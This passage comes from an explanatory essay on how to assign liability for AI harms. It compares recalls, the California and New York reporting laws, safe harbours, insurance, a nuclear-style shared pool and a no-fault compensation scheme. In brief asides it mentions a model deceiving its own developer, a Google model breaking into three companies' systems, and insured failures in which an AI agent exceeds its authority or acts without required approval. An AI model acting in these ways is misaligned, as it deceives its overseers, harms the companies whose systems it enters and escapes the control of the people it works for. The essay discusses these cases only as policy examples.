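American carmakers certify that their cars meet federal standards and don't need approval for each model. The regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect. It estimates that safety technologies saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. Carmakers introduced some of those technologies before any rule required them, so regulation doesn't account for all of the lives saved. The economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva estimated in 2011 that a 10% rise in a model's recall rate cut its accidents by about 1%.

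A recall protects people who would never have sued, and it can happen before most of them get hurt. A developer could withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within hours, much faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars. The developer couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded, so checks before release matter more for downloadable models.

Safety rules could also make users careless. Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drive more dangerously in safer cars, but Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found little sign of this when they studied seat-belt laws in 2003. Drivers still suffer much of the harm from a crash. Similarly, a hospital would still bear much of its losses from an AI agent if regulation made the agent safer but didn't promise to cover those losses.

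### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model;
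- send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally; and
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties above, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for companies of this size.

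New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They dropped that ban when they brought the act closer to California's law.

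Neither state approves models before release or requires an independent audit. A developer in California has to publish how far it used outside testers, but it doesn't have to use any. California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow, covering mostly deaths and injuries, plus some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A model that breaks into three companies' systems without hurting anyone, as Google's did in May 2026, might not count.

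California keeps the incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries. This should make developers more willing to report, but it won't help victims much. In the medical device study described earlier, problem reports led to more lawsuits only when the FDA made them public.

Ramakrishnan wants the law to empower government officials or independent firms to check how well developers investigate and reduce risks. Publishing a plan doesn't show whether it is any good. Today's outside experts also have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Many probably still own shares in the companies they used to work for, and academics depend on the industry's goodwill. Victims may therefore struggle to find an expert willing to testify for them, even when a court has ordered the developer to hand over its records.

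A legal right of access would solve part of this problem, because a developer couldn't punish a critical tester by denying it access to the next model. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A right of access wouldn't stop testers from owning shares in the developers they test, so the law would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

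### Should meeting the standard protect a developer from lawsuits?

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a set standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, for example, a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence against some claims over data breaches. American makers of certain medical devices have much stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's full approval process.

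A safe harbour works like a negligence rule with the standard of care written down in advance. Developers can't predict what a jury will think in five years, so that certainty gives them a strong reason to comply. Lawmakers can also make disclosure a condition of protection, as the proposed RISE Act does, which gives developers a reason to publish information they might otherwise withhold.

The weakness is that the developer has little legal reason to do more than the standard requires. In the example of the two agents, if basic testing earned full protection, the developer would stop doing exhaustive tests on the intensive-care agent, and the total cost would rise from $60,000 to $72,000. The problem gets worse as the standard ages. A framework written for chatbots in 2024 might not cover agents that leave each other messages.

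Ordinary negligence law can require a precaution before it becomes industry practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tugs had radios then, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. A safe harbour based on industry practice would have protected the owners.

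Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making compliance only evidence of reasonable care, or by letting the protection expire unless someone updates the standard. Ramakrishnan suggests the opposite of a safe harbour. If a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe and hadn't used a precaution that a comparable developer was already using, it would owe extra damages or penalties, and its directors could be personally liable. Every developer would then have to keep up with the most careful one. But developers might also quietly agree not to adopt expensive safeguards, because the extra liability applies only when a comparable developer already uses the precaution.

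### How insurance brings a distant loss closer

A company that might cause a disaster once in a century can easily ignore the risk this year. If it has to buy insurance, it pays a premium every year. Trout explains that basing premiums on risk brings the expected loss forward and spreads it over time, so the company saves money as soon as it becomes safer. A judgment-proof company wouldn't choose to buy much cover, so the law may have to require it.

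Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer chose the basic safety regime although its model might do $200 billion of damage. If it had to buy $10 billion of cover, and the insurer charged exactly the expected payout, the premium would be $100 million under the basic regime and $50 million under the advanced one. With safety spending and the expected loss of its own assets added, the developer's total cost would be $160 million under the basic regime and $125 million under the advanced one, so it would switch to the advanced regime. The policy would have to cover about $32.5 billion to make the comprehensive regime its cheapest choice.

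All of this depends on the insurer seeing what the developer does. With a flat premium, the developer would go back to the basic regime, with no financial reason to prevent accidents small enough for the policy to cover in full.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, accepts that insurance often fails to improve safety. Insurers tend to give small customers a standard policy and little attention, but they scrutinize policies above about $100 million much more closely. Insurance against routine pollution has had little benefit and sometimes seems to make companies more careless, but insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to make them safer.

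Insurers can make their customers much safer by monitoring them well. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, who inspect power plants regularly and help set each plant's premium. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, also have a good record, because the customers pay for each other's accidents and so have a reason to watch each other.

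Insurers can also cut their costs without preventing any harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped customers hide damaging information after a breach. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better alongside clear, strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court. This is a fairly good argument for strict liability if developers will be insured anyway, though lawyers could still dispute whether the AI caused the harm.

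Insurers may judge some AI risks better than developers do. Trout points out that the company building powerful agents fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers are usually more cautious about risks they don't understand. But they have also failed to anticipate losses, most famously those from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

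Trout would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that covers nothing else. Requiring insurance against every small harm would do less, partly because customers already punish companies for many everyday failures. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a "captive", an insurer that the developer owns, because nobody outside the company would then check the risk.

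### What AI insurance can companies buy?

Many older business insurance policies cover AI accidents because nobody thought to exclude them, which insurers call "silent AI". Trout and colleagues, who include people from insurers and AI developers, say that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents still comes from such policies and that insurers haven't priced it. In one survey they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

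American insurers have started to close this gap by excluding AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the body that drafts standard liability policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an insurance marketplace had found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July, with 2,369 in force. If a builder used AI for a single cost estimate, a later claim over the whole project might not be covered.

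Some insurers now sell explicit AI cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving this way while American ones remain focused on exclusions. CFC, for example, added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

The hospital in the running example might soon find insurance closer to its needs. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for businesses that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027. The policy covers failures such as an agent exceeding its authority or acting without a required approval. It may pay for bodily injury claims and the cost of investigating the incident. An insurer that asked about backups before setting the price could make users more careful, which full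 developer liability can't easily do.

Developers themselves have a harder time getting enough insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) relays a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive insurer, which a company owns to cover its own risks. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers". Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

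Insurers worry most about many customers having the same accident at once. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims in a week. They think policies worth billions could be available by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model provider. A deployer with such a policy would have no cover when the developer was at fault, so it would depend even more on being able to sue.

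If lawmakers required insurance before insurers offered enough of it, they would in effect ban the activity. For example, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals, so tankers carrying Iranian oil couldn't unload when they lost access to insurance. Some supporters of strict AI rules might welcome an effective ban, but they should argue for it openly.

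### The nuclear industry's shared bill

When commercial nuclear power began, insurers wouldn't cover the plants. Congress solved this by capping liability in the Price-Anderson Act. Each American plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a small surcharge for legal costs. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that, Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

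The nuclear liability system makes the plant's operator bear the cost, so the operator's insurance pays even if the reactor's designer made the mistake. This makes claims simpler, but it is almost the reverse of full developer liability, because the operator is more like a hospital using an AI model than the company that built it. The comparison works better for a developer that runs its model on its own servers, since it is both designer and operator.

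Sharing the bill for an accident weakens each operator's incentive to prevent one. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the owner of the one that fails pays only about 1% of the shared layer. The other owners pay the rest, so owners have a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators founded an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance, though probably more out of fear of tougher regulation and public anger than because they shared the bill.

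An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $2 billion after a $10 billion disaster, including the one that caused it. They would therefore have a much stronger reason than nuclear operators to inspect each other, although they would be reluctant to open their research to competitors. A developer's share could also rise with its risk, as a good insurer's premium does.

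A government fund that doesn't adjust its charges for risk does the least for safety. Trout expects national compensation funds, such as the American one for oil spills, to create the worst moral hazard of any kind of insurance. The American fund for vaccine injuries, for example, collects 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so a manufacturer pays the same tax whether its vaccine injures many people or none. That may be acceptable for vaccines, which the FDA approves before sale, but AI models have no such check.

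### A workers' compensation scheme for AI injuries

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), Logue proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from the use of AI, whoever was at fault. Victims would claim fixed benefits from an administrative body, as in workers' compensation, but would lose the right to sue under state law.

Logue thinks this makes sense only under three conditions. The companies must be able to prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else can. Consumers must be unlikely to respond to the cost themselves, partly because their health insurer doesn't charge more when they use a risky AI product. The remaining risk must also be insurable, which means accidents mostly happen independently of one another. Logue excludes financial advice because a market crash hurts everyone at once, and no AI adviser can prevent it.

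The scheme fits the case of the patient with the missing scan quite well. Patients can't protect themselves from the agent, and the hospital would still have a reason to keep backups, because the scheme wouldn't cover its lost income, which isn't a physical injury. The scheme also resembles workers' compensation, the one rule with good evidence behind it, which seems to have reduced deaths at work.

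The insurability condition is the weak point of Logue's scheme. Accidents with self-driving cars or robots may be largely independent, but injuries from a general-purpose model might not be if three providers supply most of the market. If a bad update disrupted a thousand hospitals on the same night, the losses would arrive together, as they do in a market crash. The scheme therefore seems better suited to ordinary injuries than to the disasters that worry supporters of strict liability. Ending lawsuits would also end court-ordered disclosure, although the administrative body could replace it if it had the power to demand records and publish them.

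### How the options compare

| Option | Developer care | User care | Disclosure | Very large harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full developer liability | Strong incentive, up to what the developer can pay | Lower, mainly among business customers | Lawsuits expose records but discourage some testing | Weak beyond the developer's assets |
| Testing and reporting rules | Raise the minimum | Little change | Good, if someone checks the reports | Can prevent harm, if the regulator knows what to look for |
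| Safe harbour | Good up to the standard, weak beyond it | Higher, because users bear more losses | Good, if disclosure is a condition | Weak if the standard misses the danger |
| Compulsory insurance | Better if the insurer inspects and adjusts the price | Better if users need their own cover | Goes to the insurer, not the public | Helps up to the policy limit |
| Shared industry pool | Weaker for each member, but rivals watch each other | Depends on whether users can claim | Mostly between members | Pays up to the cap |
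| Logue's scheme | Good for frequent injuries | Deployers still pay; consumers change little | Weaker without lawsuits | Poor fit when many accidents share a cause |

Reporting rules look like the best place to start, because most of the other options depend on the information they would provide. Insurers can't set a sensible premium without knowing what has gone wrong before, which is partly why Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. Regulators need the same reports to update a safe harbour, and victims need them to find out that they have a claim.
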